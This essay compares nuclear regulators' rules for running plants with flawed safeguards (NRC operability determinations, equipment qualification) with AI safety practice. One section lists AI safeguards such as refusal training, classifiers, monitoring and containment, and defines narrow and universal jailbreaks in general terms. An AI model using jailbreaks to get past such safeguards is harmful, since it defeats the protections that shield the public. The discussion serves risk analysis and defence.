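# Operating with a flawed safeguard: presumptions and interim risk decisions in engineering and AI

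## Safeguards, qualification and the decision after a flaw is found

A safeguard is a component, system or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm. Examples include an emergency pump in a nuclear power station, a stall warning in an aircraft, and a filter that stops an AI model from giving out weapons instructions. Before a safeguard goes into service, a regulator or a company checks it against a standard and approves it. Sometimes people discover later that it doesn't meet the standard. The repair may take hours or years, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether the plant, the aircraft or the model may stay in operation.

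Nuclear regulators have written detailed rules for deciding what to do after a flaw is found in a safeguard, and much of the vocabulary for this decision comes from them. AI companies now face the same decision with much newer safeguards.

### A pump motor with no accident test

Suppose an electric motor drives a safety injection pump, which forces water into a reactor's core if a broken pipe drains the cooling system. Operators have started the motor once a month for ten years, and it has run well every time. Then an engineer reviewing the files finds no record that anyone tested this type of motor in the heat and steam that a broken pipe would release.

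The motor normally stands in a cool, dry room, but after a pipe break it would have to run in hot steam under pressure. Such a break is a design-basis accident, an accident that a plant's designers must assume will happen and must show the plant can withstand.

The engineer has found a gap in the motor's qualification, the documented evidence that a safeguard will perform its safety function under the conditions its designers had in mind. In the United States, a federal rule, the eCFR's *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*, sets out what that evidence must contain. The plant must work out how temperature and pressure would change over time at the motor's location in the worst accident in which it has to run. It must also account for humidity, chemical sprays and radiation. Before a motor is tested, it must be aged, naturally or artificially,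 to the condition it would reach at the end of its installed life. If a full test of an identical motor is not available, the plant may rely on tests of a similar one, on operating experience under similar conditions, or on analysis backed by partial test data. It must keep the results in a file that inspectors can audit for as long as the motor stays in the plant.

### Three questions

The discovery raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Does the motor meet its standard? Will it work in an accident? Is it safe to keep the reactor running until the repair?

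The motor does not meet its standard because it lacks adequate documentation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, applied the same test when it fined plants that had missed a 1985 deadline for qualifying their equipment. The NRC's *Modified Enforcement Policy Relating to 10 CFR 50.49* (1988) defines unqualified equipment as equipment without adequate documentation that it will do its job in the relevant environment, so even a motor in perfect order can be unqualified. Base fines ranged from $75,000 to $300,000, depending on how many systems and components were affected. To keep the process quick, the NRC assumed that unqualified equipment could affect the system it belonged to, and a plant that clearly should have known about the missing documentation could not reduce its fine by testing the equipment afterwards.

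Whether the motor will work is a physical question. Reactor equipment is called operable if it can perform its specified safety function and has all the power, cooling and other support it needs. The required standard of proof is reasonable assurance, which the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019) explains as a high degree of confidence short of certainty. A pump that will not run is inoperable without further analysis, and Murley's *Guidance on Action to Be Taken Following Discovery of Potentially Nonconforming Equipment* told the NRC's regional offices that plants should declare it so immediately. The motor with the missing record is harder to judge because its capability is in doubt even though it shows no physical sign of damage.

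A component can fail its standard and still be operable. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors, gives the example of a component that is supposed to withstand 30 years of radiation when a corrected analysis supports only 15 years. If the component has absorbed much less than 15 years' worth of radiation, there may be good reason to expect it to work today. The NRC's public document library (2018) lists a letter about a similar case, sent with plant event report 86-031. Environmental tests indicated that a safety injection pump motor would have functioned normally in an accident.

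A safeguard may also be qualified but unable to do its job. In October 1996, staff at the Vogtle plant in Georgia found no cooling water flowing through one of the two heat exchangers on a safety injection pump motor, and too little through the other. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-52* (1997) reports that maintenance workers had installed gaskets the wrong way round. The motor had a qualified life, the period over which its test evidence holds. But the pump would have had to run for about 24 hours after a medium-sized pipe break, and the plant's engineers calculated that the motor's bearings could have failed within the first two hours.

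A safeguard can be inoperable even when nothing is broken. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Nuclear Safety Catch at the Susquehanna Nuclear Plant* describes an operator who noticed loose pipe sections near an air-conditioning unit in a pump room. An earthquake could have thrown the pipes into the unit, and heat from the running motors could then have raised the room above the temperature for which its electrical equipment was qualified. The plant declared the pumps inoperable.

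Whether it is safe to keep the plant running depends on more than the motor. It also depends on what other pumps are available, how likely a pipe break is in the coming weeks, how long the repair will take, and what dangers a shutdown would bring. The relevant quantity is the interim risk, the added chance of harm between the discovery of the flaw and its repair. Operators might reasonably accept a doubtful motor for a day but not for a year. These periods can be long. The federal qualification rule dates from January 1983, and under the eCFR text, reactors already licensed could obtain extensions to November 1985 for particular pieces of equipment.

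The 1988 NRC policy required a plant that found a qualification gap to decide promptly whether the equipment was operable, set a reasonable schedule for closing the gap, and write a justification for continued operation. These duties addressed different concerns, so fulfilling one did not settle the others.

### Why ten good years prove little

The motor's service record provides almost no evidence that it would work in an accident, when it must start and then keep running in hot steam. Ten years of monthly starts make 120 tests. If none has failed, a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) puts the chance of a failed start below about 2.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound is useful, but it applies to starts in a cool, dry room, where the tests took place.

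Accident conditions can also cause failures that do not occur in ordinary service, even in a milder form. The NRC (1981) told plants about a laboratory test in which heat made a grommet inside an electrical connector expand. The sealing material squeezed outwards and stripped the insulation from the wires, which then shorted in the steam and chemical spray. In a cool room, the grommet would have kept working indefinitely. Mcdonald describes other tests, run for the reactor maker Westinghouse, in which valve actuator motors failed during the accident-steam stage. Westinghouse then tried different bearings and greases and studied how steam entering the motors affected them.

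It also matters how long a safeguard must keep working, which engineers call its mission time. At Vogtle the mission time was about a day, so a half-hour test could have ended well before the bearings failed. The federal rule requires ageing before the test because the accident may come in the motor's last year, when the insulation is weakest.

The same logic explains why the rule exempts equipment in what the eCFR text calls a mild environment, where conditions never become significantly more severe than in normal operation. Ordinary service there is similar enough to an accident to show how the equipment would perform in one, which isn't true for the pump motor.

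### The possible decisions

With the three questions separated, the people in charge of the plant have four broad choices.

- They can continue unchanged and fix the gap at the next convenient opportunity, because the evidence persuades them that the motor would work.
- They can continue with compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes or aids used until the repair. The NRC training text mentions manual actions and temporary equipment.
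- They can restrict operation, for example by running at lower power or only for a limited number of days.
- They can put the plant in a safe state, such as shutdown, in which it no longer needs the flawed safeguard.

The choice depends heavily on redundancy. Reactors usually have two or more separate sets of emergency equipment, called trains, each able to do the job alone, so a single failure does not remove the protection. The licence contains limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment that must be in working order. Under the NRC's *Operability Guidance*, a plant that falls below that minimum must shut down or take whatever remedial action the licence permits. Often that action is to make the repair within an allowed time. Licences typically let a plant run on one train out of two for a specified period, according to the NRC inspection manual.

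A redundant pump motor protects against a random breakdown, but it protects poorly against a weakness that every motor of its type shares. If both trains use the same type of motor, both lack the same test, and similar steam could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In its plan for reviewing reactor designs, the NRC (2007) says the purpose of environmental qualification is to avoid such failures.

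If the plant cannot show that the motor is operable, the 1988 NRC policy requires it to follow its licence for any equipment the licence covers, which may mean shutting down. For other equipment, the plant may keep running if separate, qualified equipment can do the job, or if limited administrative controls can make sure that the job gets done.

Shutdown has its own drawbacks, including safety risks. Under the NRC manual, the regulator may excuse a temporary breach of the licence in circumstances such as a forced shutdown with no corresponding safety benefit, or a possible shutdown in severe weather when the electricity grid is already under strain.

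None of the four choices repairs the flaw. An NRC review listed several permanent remedies for electric pumps exposed to a steam-line break, including qualified replacement motors and a pump in a separate room. The San Onofre plant in California added forced oil cooling for the motor bearings, which would be enough only if everything else was already qualified.

### The counterparts in AI

Companies that offer AI models to the public rely on several kinds of safeguard, usually in combination.

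- Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines dangerous requests.
- Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what users send and what the model returns, and block dangerous material.
- Usage monitoring is the review of activity records, by staff and by software, to find misuse and act on it.
- Containment limits what the model can reach when it acts on a computer, for instance by running it in an isolated environment without an internet connection.
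- Access controls determine who may use a model, or its most dangerous capabilities, and who can copy the model's files.

The usual flaw in refusal training and classifiers is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small group of them, perhaps because a classifier misses an odd phrasing, while a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests. An attacker with a long project would need a new narrow jailbreak at every step but could reuse a universal one. How serious either kind is also depends on the capability gain, which is how much more the attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with the tools already available.

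The pump-motor questions apply fairly directly to AI. Suppose a company released a model because nobody found a universal jailbreak in testing, and an outside researcher then finds one. The safeguard no longer meets its standard. Two separate questions remain, whether it would still stop most real attackers and whether the company should keep offering the model during the repair. Months of ordinary use without a known incident do little to answer them, because most users never try to break a classifier, just as the pump motor isn't exposed to steam on most days at a reactor.

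The company's choices are also similar. It can leave the model as it is, add closer monitoring, limit the model to customers it has vetted, or withdraw it. Withdrawal is the safe state. A company can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies if it has published the model's files for anyone to download.

### Four approaches and their defaults

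People who make this decision seldom have all the evidence they want, so their choice depends heavily on what they assume in the meantime. There are four main approaches.

The United States reactor rule starts from the presumption that a safeguard once declared operable remains operable until there is information to the contrary. By default, the reactor keeps running.

The opposite approach is to restrict operation first. Under this approach, the flaw is reason enough to stop relying on the safeguard, and operators limit or halt operation by default until someone shows that the safeguard will work.

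Under a numerical cap on interim risk, analysts estimate how much risk the flaw adds and for how long. By default, operation continues only while the total stays under a limit agreed beforehand. This approach requires no assumption about whether the individual safeguard still works.

The remaining approach permits operation until a deadline, as long as substitute measures are in place. It requires these measures whether or not the flawed safeguard would have worked. If the safeguard has not been repaired by the deadline, the default is to stop operating.

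## Presuming that a safeguard still works: the United States reactor rule

The NRC calls the American rule the presumption of operability and sets it out in Chapter 0326 of its inspection manual. The manual's contents list of 28 August 2026 still shows the chapter's edition of 1 October 2019, the date it took effect, as current (NRC, 2026).

The NRC wrote the chapter for its inspectors. The company that holds the licence decides whether its equipment is operable, and inspectors review some of those decisions. The chapter applies to equipment that must be operable under the plant's technical specifications, the part of a reactor's licence that sets operating limits and the minimum equipment. It also applies to any other system that this equipment needs to work.

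### Reasons for the presumption

Operators test standby emergency equipment, such as pumps and generators, at intervals, and between tests they must assume either that it would work or that it wouldn't. Under the NRC chapter, periodic tests support the assumption that it would work, and operators supplement them with rounds, log readings and alarms. If a good test result counted only on the day of the test, a plant would hardly ever have operable standby equipment.

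The NRC also classes every component as either operable or inoperable, with no category for equipment under investigation. If a doubt were enough to end operable status, every open question would count as a failure, and the licence's time limit for shutting down would begin. Engineers, inspectors and suppliers constantly raise questions about a large plant, and many turn out to be harmless. Shutting down for each one would put the plant through repeated transients, which are swings in power, temperature and pressure that the NRC lists among the things to avoid.

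Engineering margins are another reason for the presumption that a safeguard still works. An earlier edition of the chapter, the NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), explains that designers build in margins so that some loss of quality does not immediately stop a component from doing its job. Many plants add more margin. A departure from the standard is therefore fairly weak evidence that the component would fail.

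The presumption concerns only what the equipment can do. Anyone judging operability must assume that the accident happens, so a plant may not argue that a doubtful pump is operable because pipe breaks are rare. For that reason, the NRC does not accept probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely various accidents are, as a basis for an operability decision. The plant may use such calculations to decide how quickly to settle the question and make the repair.

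If every recorded query took equipment out of service, staff would have a reason to stop recording them. This further argument seems plausible but does not appear in the chapter.

The case for the presumption is strongest for equipment whose routine tests resemble its emergency duty. A diesel generator that starts and carries a load every month is briefly doing what it would do if the grid failed. The case is weaker for equipment like the pump motor that nobody had tested in steam, and critics of the presumption focus on such equipment.

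### From a discovered condition to a decision

The NRC uses the term "condition" for anything that might affect a component, such as a crack, a strange reading or a gap in the files. Evidence of a condition can come from routine tests, design reviews, walks through the plant, examinations of records, suppliers' notices or allegations. Staff usually enter conditions in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording and fixing problems.

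A senior reactor operator then judges how the condition affects the component's safety function. Senior reactor operators are individually licensed, and one on the current shift is responsible for running the plant. The operator must make the judgement without undue delay, using the information available at the time. If a pump has lost its power supply or failed a test required by the plant's licence, the operator declares it inoperable at once.

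In other cases the operator asks whether the effect is substantive, which the NRC explains as non-trivial. A condition meets that test if it impairs the component during its mission time, or if staff expect it to impair the component during an accident in which the plant would need it. The second criterion matters for faults such as bad insulation, which may cause no trouble until steam reaches it.

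If the effect isn't substantive, the presumption stands. The plant deals with the condition through its corrective action programme and keeps running. The NRC states that a question, a concern or the existence of a condition does not automatically remove the presumption.

If the effect is substantive, the plant can no longer presume that the component is operable, but this does not in itself make the component inoperable. The plant must give a further basis for calling it operable in an operability determination. Engineers or licensing staff may write the determination, but the senior reactor operator on shift must approve it, because the shift crew controls the plant and would have to carry out whatever the licence requires if the component were found inoperable.

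The operator can conclude only that a component is operable or that it is inoperable. A determination may rest on limited information if that information is enough for reasonable assurance. If relevant facts are missing, the plant should collect them and decide promptly. If new information later overturns a finding that the component was operable, the plant should declare it inoperable.

For some equipment, the NRC gives the operator much less discretion. Pumps and valves undergo regular tests under an engineering code, which sets limits for their performance. When a pump's results cross the limit that calls for action, the plant must declare the pump inoperable as soon as staff recognise the result. Staff may recalibrate the instruments and repeat the test only after the declaration, unless an instrument was obviously faulty during the test itself. If a flaw in the piping and vessels that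 hold the reactor's cooling water fails the code's acceptance standards, the plant should also declare the component inoperable. The NRC's reason is the importance of what those components do. In these cases, the NRC treats failing the standard as being inoperable, so the presumption that the equipment still works does not apply.

### How the presumption differs from reasonable assurance

The NRC warns inspectors not to confuse the presumption that equipment works with reasonable assurance that it does. While the presumption holds, a plant does not have to show again that its equipment works, and anyone who disagrees has to produce evidence. Once the plant does have to make its case, reasonable assurance is the standard its evidence must meet. That evidence must concern the newly discovered condition, whereas the presumption rests on an earlier declaration.

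For the motor with no steam test, the plant can rely on its years-old declaration that the motor is operable as long as the presumption holds. Once the presumption is gone, the plant needs evidence that gives a high degree of confidence that the motor would run in steam, and ten years of starts in a cool room would not provide it.

Under the reasonable assurance standard, the NRC accepts that a component may be operable even though its chance of failure has risen, as long as the increase has not eroded confidence in it. The chapter gives no figure for how large an increase would do that. If a motor's chance of failing on demand doubled from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, most engineers would probably still call it operable. At one in fifty, they might disagree with one another.

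The threshold for losing the presumption is not entirely clear. In one passage, the presumption ends only when it is apparent that a condition has a substantive effect or would be expected to have one in an accident. In another, it lasts until there is enough evidence of something that "could or would" prevent the component from working. "Could" is a much easier standard to meet. The choice between the two passages might decide the case, because a missing steam test shows that the motor could fail but gives no positive reason to expect that it will.

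The chapter's paragraph on environmental qualification doesn't resolve this. A plant that finds it lacks an adequate basis for a component's qualification should determine whether the gap removes the presumption and, if so, begin an operability determination. If the component is likely to fail later in the accident, the plant must then also show with reasonable assurance that the failure would not disable another safety function.

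### What goes into an operability determination

The NRC lists six things that a determination may contain. For the pump motor they would look roughly like this.

- The component affected, which is the motor of one safety injection pump.
- The extent of the condition. The motor on the other pump may be the same model with the same gap in its file.
- The requirements in the licence that apply to the motor, including the rule that calls for an accident test or an accepted substitute.
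- The specified safety function, such as starting on a signal after a pipe break and running for a day.
- The effect of the condition on that function, which here means what hot steam would do to the insulation, bearings and connections.
- The conclusion on reasonable assurance, with the reasons for it and any compensatory measures on which it depends.

The evidence can be an analysis, a full or partial test, experience from actual events, engineering judgement or a mixture. It has to cover supporting systems and every operating state in which the plant needs the component. The NRC gives the example of a ventilation system that equipment may need in summer but not in winter. A plant that leaves such a system broken through the winter should recheck its reasoning periodically, because the reasoning no longer holds when the weather changes.

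Once there is a formal determination, the plant should write all this down in enough detail for a specialist in the subject to follow it. If the operator decides at the earlier stage that the effect isn't substantive, the plant's own procedures govern the paperwork, and the record may be a log entry or a ticked box. The operator might not write down the reasons, so the NRC expects inspectors to ask for them. This is a weakness, because the decision that there is nothing substantive to analyse may be the one that most needs checking.

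### A hot bearing on a diesel generator

The NRC illustrates the procedure with an emergency diesel generator, which powers a reactor's safety equipment when the electricity grid fails. During a routine test, staff notice that one of the generator's bearings is running hotter than usual. The senior reactor operator considers the reading and decides that the presumption of operability still holds, so the plant makes no formal determination.

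An inspector who disagrees should present credible technical evidence that is new or differs from what the operator considered. A feeling that the bearing looks bad is not enough. The NRC suggests that the inspector might show that the temperature has been climbing from test to test without anyone noticing, or that the manufacturer's manual limits the bearing to a temperature below the alarm temperature.

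The NRC gives no figures, but an example with invented ones shows why such evidence would matter. Suppose that the alarm sounds at 90°C, and that after four hours the generator has passed its test with no alarm, but the bearing is at 82°C and still warming by a quarter of a degree an hour. At that rate it would reach 90°C after another 32 hours. If the generator has to run for 30 days after an accident, passing the test doesn't show that it can. Suppose too that the manual sets a limit of 80°C for long runs. The bearing is already above that limit, so an operator who relied on the alarm was using the wrong one.

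With evidence like this, the inspector raises the matter with the plant rather than declaring the generator inoperable. The plant should then address the matter in an operability determination. The plant might conclude that the generator is operable, perhaps because the manufacturer's data show that the temperature levels off before causing damage.

The NRC's 2015 text has a similar example in which the plant was supposed to act sooner. A generator passes its monthly test, but an analysis of bearing vibration could show that it would not last its 30-day mission time. It might still pass several more tests, because each lasts only a few hours. No rule required the plant to record vibration, but once it had identified the condition, it was supposed to assess operability immediately. In the later example, the operator makes a judgement before any formal assessment, and the inspector then needs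 evidence to overturn it.

If the inspector and the plant cannot agree, the inspector goes to NRC managers. If the NRC's regional office and its headquarters experts disagree about a component, the regional administrator decides.

Inspectors review only a sample of these cases. The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since 1 July 2026, requires them to review at least 13 assessments a year at a site with one reactor, 17 with two and 20 with three. The quota is smaller for the two newest reactors at Vogtle. Inspectors are supposed to choose equipment that matters for risk and check that plant staff looked beyond the most prominent symptom, which for the bearing would mean asking why it was hot.

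### A supplier's notice that names the plant

The chapter's other example starts with a notice under Part 21, the federal regulation on reporting defects in nuclear equipment. According to the NRC, the presumption of operability "may be lost" if a plant receives a Part 21 notice that names the plant and concerns a defective component installed there.

A defect notice does not by itself establish whether the defect substantively affects the safety function or whether the component is inoperable. The plant still has to determine what the defect would do to that function. A relay that sticks only in severe cold may be a defective product but still work in a heated room. If the defect would prevent the relay from switching on an emergency pump, its effect is clearly substantive, and the plant must find another basis for relying on the relay or declare it inoperable.

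The NRC contrasts this with more general news, such as a report that a small internal part has failed in similar equipment elsewhere. The plant may first investigate through its corrective action programme. It might not be able to see the part directly, but it can look for other effects that a failing part would cause, and it may count their absence as evidence that the equipment is operable. If there is nothing to observe either way, it can compare its equipment's running hours, operating cycles, maintenance and past failures with those of the equipment that failed. If this produces too little evidence to question the presumption, the component remains operable without a formal determination.

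The cases differ in how closely the evidence fits the plant. A notice that names the site and a component on its premises leaves little to infer, whereas a failure at another site might have come from poor maintenance there, so it is sensible to treat them differently. But the more lenient treatment is only as reliable as the symptoms it depends on. If a part fails only in accident conditions, there would be no knock-on effects in normal running whether or not the part was sound.

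### From the 1991 letter to the 2019 rewrite

The NRC first sent guidance of this kind to all plants in Generic Letter 91-18 on 7 November 1991. The letter's central principle, as quoted in NRC (1997), is that the licence itself authorises a plant to run with degraded but operable equipment, and the plant "does not need further justification". The plant must still find and correct the problem promptly.

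In May 1997, NRC staff proposed a restriction on that principle for plants waiting for the NRC to approve a repair or design change. Such a plant could keep running as long as the necessary equipment was operable, but if it shut down for any reason, it could not restart until the approval came through. Commenters called this arbitrary and said it had no basis in safety. They had a good point, since the equipment would be in the same state before and after the shutdown. In October the NRC dropped the restriction, so a plant with operable equipment could restart as well as keep running. Citing the effect on plant operation, the NRC issued this revised guidance ahead of its other planned changes.

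On 26 September 2005 the NRC issued a new version as part of its inspection manual (NRC, 2005), and an NRC web page confirms that it replaced both the 1991 letter and the 1997 revision. The NRC had written it for inspectors, but many plants used it to design their own procedures. The April 2008 version (NRC, 2008) had the same stated purpose. Under the NRC's *GL 91-18 Assistance Navigator Guidance*, which was for inspectors applying the older guidance, licensed operators should first determine operability, and do so immediately at the time of a potential deficiency or loss of quality.

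The guidance became Chapter 0326 in January 2014. Two revisions in late 2015 added material on earthquakes and structures and corrected a publishing error. A 2017 revision dealt mainly with leaks and edited the whole text for clarity. The 2019 edition was a complete rewrite. The 2015 and 2019 texts differ mainly in the following ways.

| Subject | 2015 text | 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a determination | A degraded, nonconforming or unanalysed condition that calls operability into question | A condition with a substantive effect, which removes the presumption |
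| Stages | An immediate determination, then a prompt one if more analysis is needed, often within 24 hours | No separate stages |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable expectation, with a high degree of confidence | Reasonable assurance, with a high degree of confidence |
| Too little information to support operability | An express instruction to declare the component inoperable | No such instruction, though the two-state rule leads to the same result |
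| Relying on an analysis that is not finished | Not a basis for the presumption unless there is already a reasonable expectation that the component works | No equivalent passage |

The NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019) lists other removals, including the material on corrective action, an appendix on maintenance, and the guidance on functionality assessments, which are the counterpart of operability determinations for equipment outside the technical specifications. The NRC now keeps the guidance on functionality assessments in its inspection procedure. The notice explains that the new sections were added to match the format of other chapters, but it gives no reason for the removals.

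The change in what starts an operability determination matters most for a safeguard that is under-qualified but has not been shown to fail. The 2015 text listed deficient qualification paperwork as an example of a nonconforming condition, and a plant that found such a condition in equipment covered by its technical specifications was to determine operability immediately. The owner of the pump motor would have had to decide that day, with whatever evidence was available, whether the motor was operable. Under the 2019 text, the owner first considers whether the missing test amounts to a substantive effect. If the owner concludes that it doesn't, no determination is required.

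The pressure for new guidance came at least partly from the industry. In June 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, presented plans for its own operability guide, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016). An NRC meeting notice from 2017 describes the aim as "consistent approaches by all licensees" and records that the industry had asked to discuss the meaning of "specified safety function". By the following summer NEI had a draft, NEI 18-03, and the NRC's *Jun 28, 2018 NEI Operability and ICM 0326 Revision* (2018) includes a comparison of it with Chapter 0326.

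The NRC and NEI then met in August 2018 to discuss when a plant should have to begin a determination, and the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2018) lists a further session in October. The NRC kept its right to review decisions made before a determination began. Marshall, in *Operability Inspections*, told one of these meetings on behalf of the NRC staff that an inspector could examine the basis for an operator's view that a deficient component was operable, even while the operator was still deciding whether a determination was needed. The sequence suggests that the industry's concern about the starting point shaped the rewrite, but it does not show who proposed the phrase "substantive functional impact".

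NEI got only part of what it wanted. *Summary of April 3, 2019, Meeting to Discuss NEI's Perspective* (Otto, 2019) records that the staff agreed to let plants use any technically acceptable evaluation method that NRC regulations allow. The staff rejected the industry's view that operability is separate from the code for testing pumps and valves, and the final text reflects the staff's position by treating failed pump tests strictly.

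At the next recorded meeting, NEI also objected to the term "reasonable assurance" in the draft and asked for "reasonable expectation", which plants used more commonly and the NRC itself had used in 2015 (Otto, 2019, *Summary of August 1, 2019, Meeting Between the NRC Staff and NEI*). By then, the NRC's regional staff had also sent in many comments. The NRC kept "reasonable assurance" in the final chapter and told inspectors there that plants may use "reasonable expectation" for their standard.

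NEI continued to promote its own guide after the rewrite. NEI (2024) announced a three-day course for control room staff, engineers and regulatory specialists. The course included a comparison of NEI 18-03 with Chapter 0326 and a session on when a plant has to begin an operability determination.

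## How engineers test whether an under-qualified component will still work

When engineers at a plant can no longer presume that a component is operable, they must show with reasonable assurance that it would work in an accident. They can rarely reproduce an accident, so they rely on calculations, tests of part of the component's function, or the performance record of similar equipment. Each method leaves out some aspect of a real accident.

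### Realistic calculations in place of conservative ones

The calculations behind a reactor's licence are deliberately pessimistic. Engineers typically assume a severe load and the weakest steel that the specification permits, then add a safety factor. A component that fails such a calculation may still be strong enough, because these assumptions are unlikely to all be true at once.

A best-estimate calculation uses the most realistic assumptions available. The NRC allows one in an operability determination even if the licence is based on a different method. Engineers may take the strength of steel from test certificates for the actual batch and that of concrete from tests on sample cylinders. They may also use newer values for damping, which is how quickly a shaking structure loses energy. A higher damping value gives a lower calculated load.

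Engineers who use measured strengths need test data and a sound statistical basis. The average strength would be a poor choice for bolts, since about half of them would be weaker. For structures, the NRC also expects plants to keep the original load factors, which scale up the expected loads, unless they can justify others.

Engineers check a best-estimate method mainly by benchmarking it against the original method, to make sure it doesn't over-predict how well the component will perform. The NRC does not prescribe the steps. A sensible benchmark would apply both methods to the same component and account for the whole difference between the results. If the new method calculates a load 20 percent lower and better damping data explain only 12 of those percentage points, the other 8 need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

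Benchmarking a new method against the original is only useful if the original was sound, because a new method that agrees with a flawed one repeats its error. The NRC's *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1979), a bulletin to plants, describes a case at Shoreham in New York where the original method was flawed. Designers had treated the steel plates that fix pipe supports to concrete as rigid. Plates can bend, which increases the pull on some bolts, and an initial investigation found that nearly half of the plates could not be treated as rigid.

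### A worked example: a pipe support with weak bolts

The loads and strengths in this example are invented, but the safety factors are real. The 1979 bulletin required the strength of a wedge-type anchor bolt to be at least four times its design load. In an August supplement, the NRC let plants operate temporarily with a factor of two or more, as long as they had a programme to restore the full margin. They had to upgrade supports "expeditiously" if workers could reach them during operation, and the rest by the next refuelling. A support with a factor below two counted as inoperable unless the plant could show that the piping system would work in the design earthquake without it.

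Suppose a bolt holds up an emergency cooling pipe and the rest of the support meets its standard. The manufacturer lists the bolt's strength as 40 kilonewtons (kN), and the licensing calculation puts the earthquake load at 10 kN, so the safety factor is four. Tests at the plant then show that the bolts can be relied on for only 18 kN. An engineer recalculates the load with realistic assumptions and gets 8 kN.

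| | Conservative load | Best-estimate load |
|---|---|---|
| Load in the design earthquake | 10 kN | 8 kN |
| Measured strength | 18 kN | 18 kN |
| Safety factor | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Permanent requirement of 4 | Fails | Fails |
| Interim threshold of 2 | Fails | Passes |

For the same bolt, the decision depends entirely on which load engineers use. The plant has to treat the support as inoperable under the conservative load, but it can keep running until the repair under the best-estimate load.

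The favourable verdict is also fragile, because the factor falls below two once the load exceeds 9 kN, only 12.5 percent above the estimate. Suppose 1.2 kN of the reduction came from a new damping value and 0.8 kN from a better figure for the pipe's weight. If the benchmark showed that the damping value did not suit this pipe, the load would rise back to 9.2 kN and the factor would drop to 1.96.

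The favourable verdict has a more basic problem. The NRC set its threshold of two for use with design loads, so the pessimism in those loads was part of the interim margin. An engineer who combines the threshold with a realistic load removes some of that margin. The plant would have to justify that reduction separately, and an inspector could reasonably object.

Even with a factor of 1.8, the calculation shows that the bolt should hold. The extra margin covers effects that the calculation omits. The NRC cited tests in which anchor bolts under repeated loading failed well below their static strength because the material had imperfections or the joints slipped. If shaking reduced the strength of the bolt in the example by 40 percent, it would hold 10.8 kN, barely more than the conservative load.

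Published strengths can be unreliable too. In *Hilti Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1986), the NRC told plants that Hilti had revised the listed capacity of a half-inch bolt after reviewing tests done at nuclear sites.

### Partial tests and similar equipment

The NRC prefers routine tests that run a system in the same arrangement and conditions as in an accident. If that would be unsafe or disturb the reactor, the plant may test the system another way and extrapolate from the result. For example, it might use an emergency pump to send water through a small test loop instead of into the reactor. Engineers can compare the pressure at low flow with the pump's known performance curve and infer what it would deliver at full flow. The inference is reasonable for general wear, but it could miss a partly blocked inlet that restricts the pump's water supply only at full flow.

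A pump that fails its test may not need repair, because the engineering code's limit may be stricter than the accident analysis requires. For example, the code might require 95 percent of the pump's original flow and the accident analysis only 85 percent, while the pump delivers 92 percent. The plant must first declare the pump inoperable, but it may then set a new limit if it shows by analysis that the pump can still do its job.

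If a pump fails a test, the plant may not simply keep repeating the test until the pump passes. A pump that fails half of its starts has a 94 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts, so a single pass after several failures is poor evidence. The first attempts may also free a stuck part or warm the oil, in which case later attempts no longer show how the pump would start after standing idle for a month. The NRC warns that repeated testing may amount to this kind of "preconditioning". The plant must find and correct the cause of a failure before testing continues. If an odd reading has no clear explanation, the plant must attribute it to the pump, not the instrument.

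When engineers cannot test or observe a component directly, they may compare it with similar equipment, using the service histories described earlier. If a relay at another plant failed after 30,000 hours and this one has run for 12,000, the comparison is mildly reassuring. But one failure doesn't show when relays of that type begin to wear out, and another might fail at 10,000 hours.

More units give better evidence about ordinary wear, but they add nothing about steam if all of them have run only in cool rooms.

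### Steam, ageing and failures caused by the accident

A plant with a gap in a component's environmental qualification may rely on reasonable assurance while it closes the gap. How hard this is depends on what is missing.

Ageing is often the easier part to calculate. A common rule of thumb is that electrical insulation lasts half as long for every 10°C rise in temperature. If tests support 40 years of service at 40°C, but the motor's room has been at 50°C, they support only about 20 years there. If the motor has been there for 12 years, it has about 8 left, and the plant has a reasonable case for relying on it until a repair next year.

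This calculation would not help if nobody had tested the motor in steam. The plant would need tests of a similar motor, or at least of its vulnerable parts, under accident conditions. Testing parts separately can miss how they affect one another. An engineer who checked each material against its temperature limit might not have foreseen the connector failure that the NRC reported in 1981.

The accident may also disable equipment that was in good order beforehand, which engineers call a consequential failure. In the NRC's example, a pipe breaks, whips around and hits a pump. In their safety analysis, engineers cannot count on that pump to deal with the accident.

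An operability determination must therefore include the credible consequential failures that the plant's designers considered. Suppose engineers find a missing restraint on a pipe next to an emergency pump. The pump passes every test, but if the pipe broke, it would swing into the pump and wreck it. If the plant needs the pump to respond to that pipe break, the pump is inoperable now, even though it is undamaged. According to the NRC, plant staff are most likely to discover such cases when they reconstruct old design records or identify a new way for equipment to fail.

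Unqualified equipment might also do its own job and then harm something else. For example, a sensor could send its signal in the first minute of an accident, then short-circuit in the steam half an hour later and cut the power to a pump. An engineer who analyzed only the sensor's signal would judge it operable. The NRC's extra requirement for components likely to fail late in an accident, described earlier, covers this case.

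### Earthquake margins

Designers qualify reactor equipment for a reference earthquake, the safe shutdown earthquake, during which the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely must keep working. In a seismic margin assessment, engineers estimate how much stronger the shaking could be before the equipment would be likely to fail. They normally report a level of ground motion that they are highly confident the component would survive.

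The NRC added this method to its operability guidance in November 2015. A plant may use the method only until it complies with its licence again. The plant should compare the component's strength with the ground-motion estimates that plants developed after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

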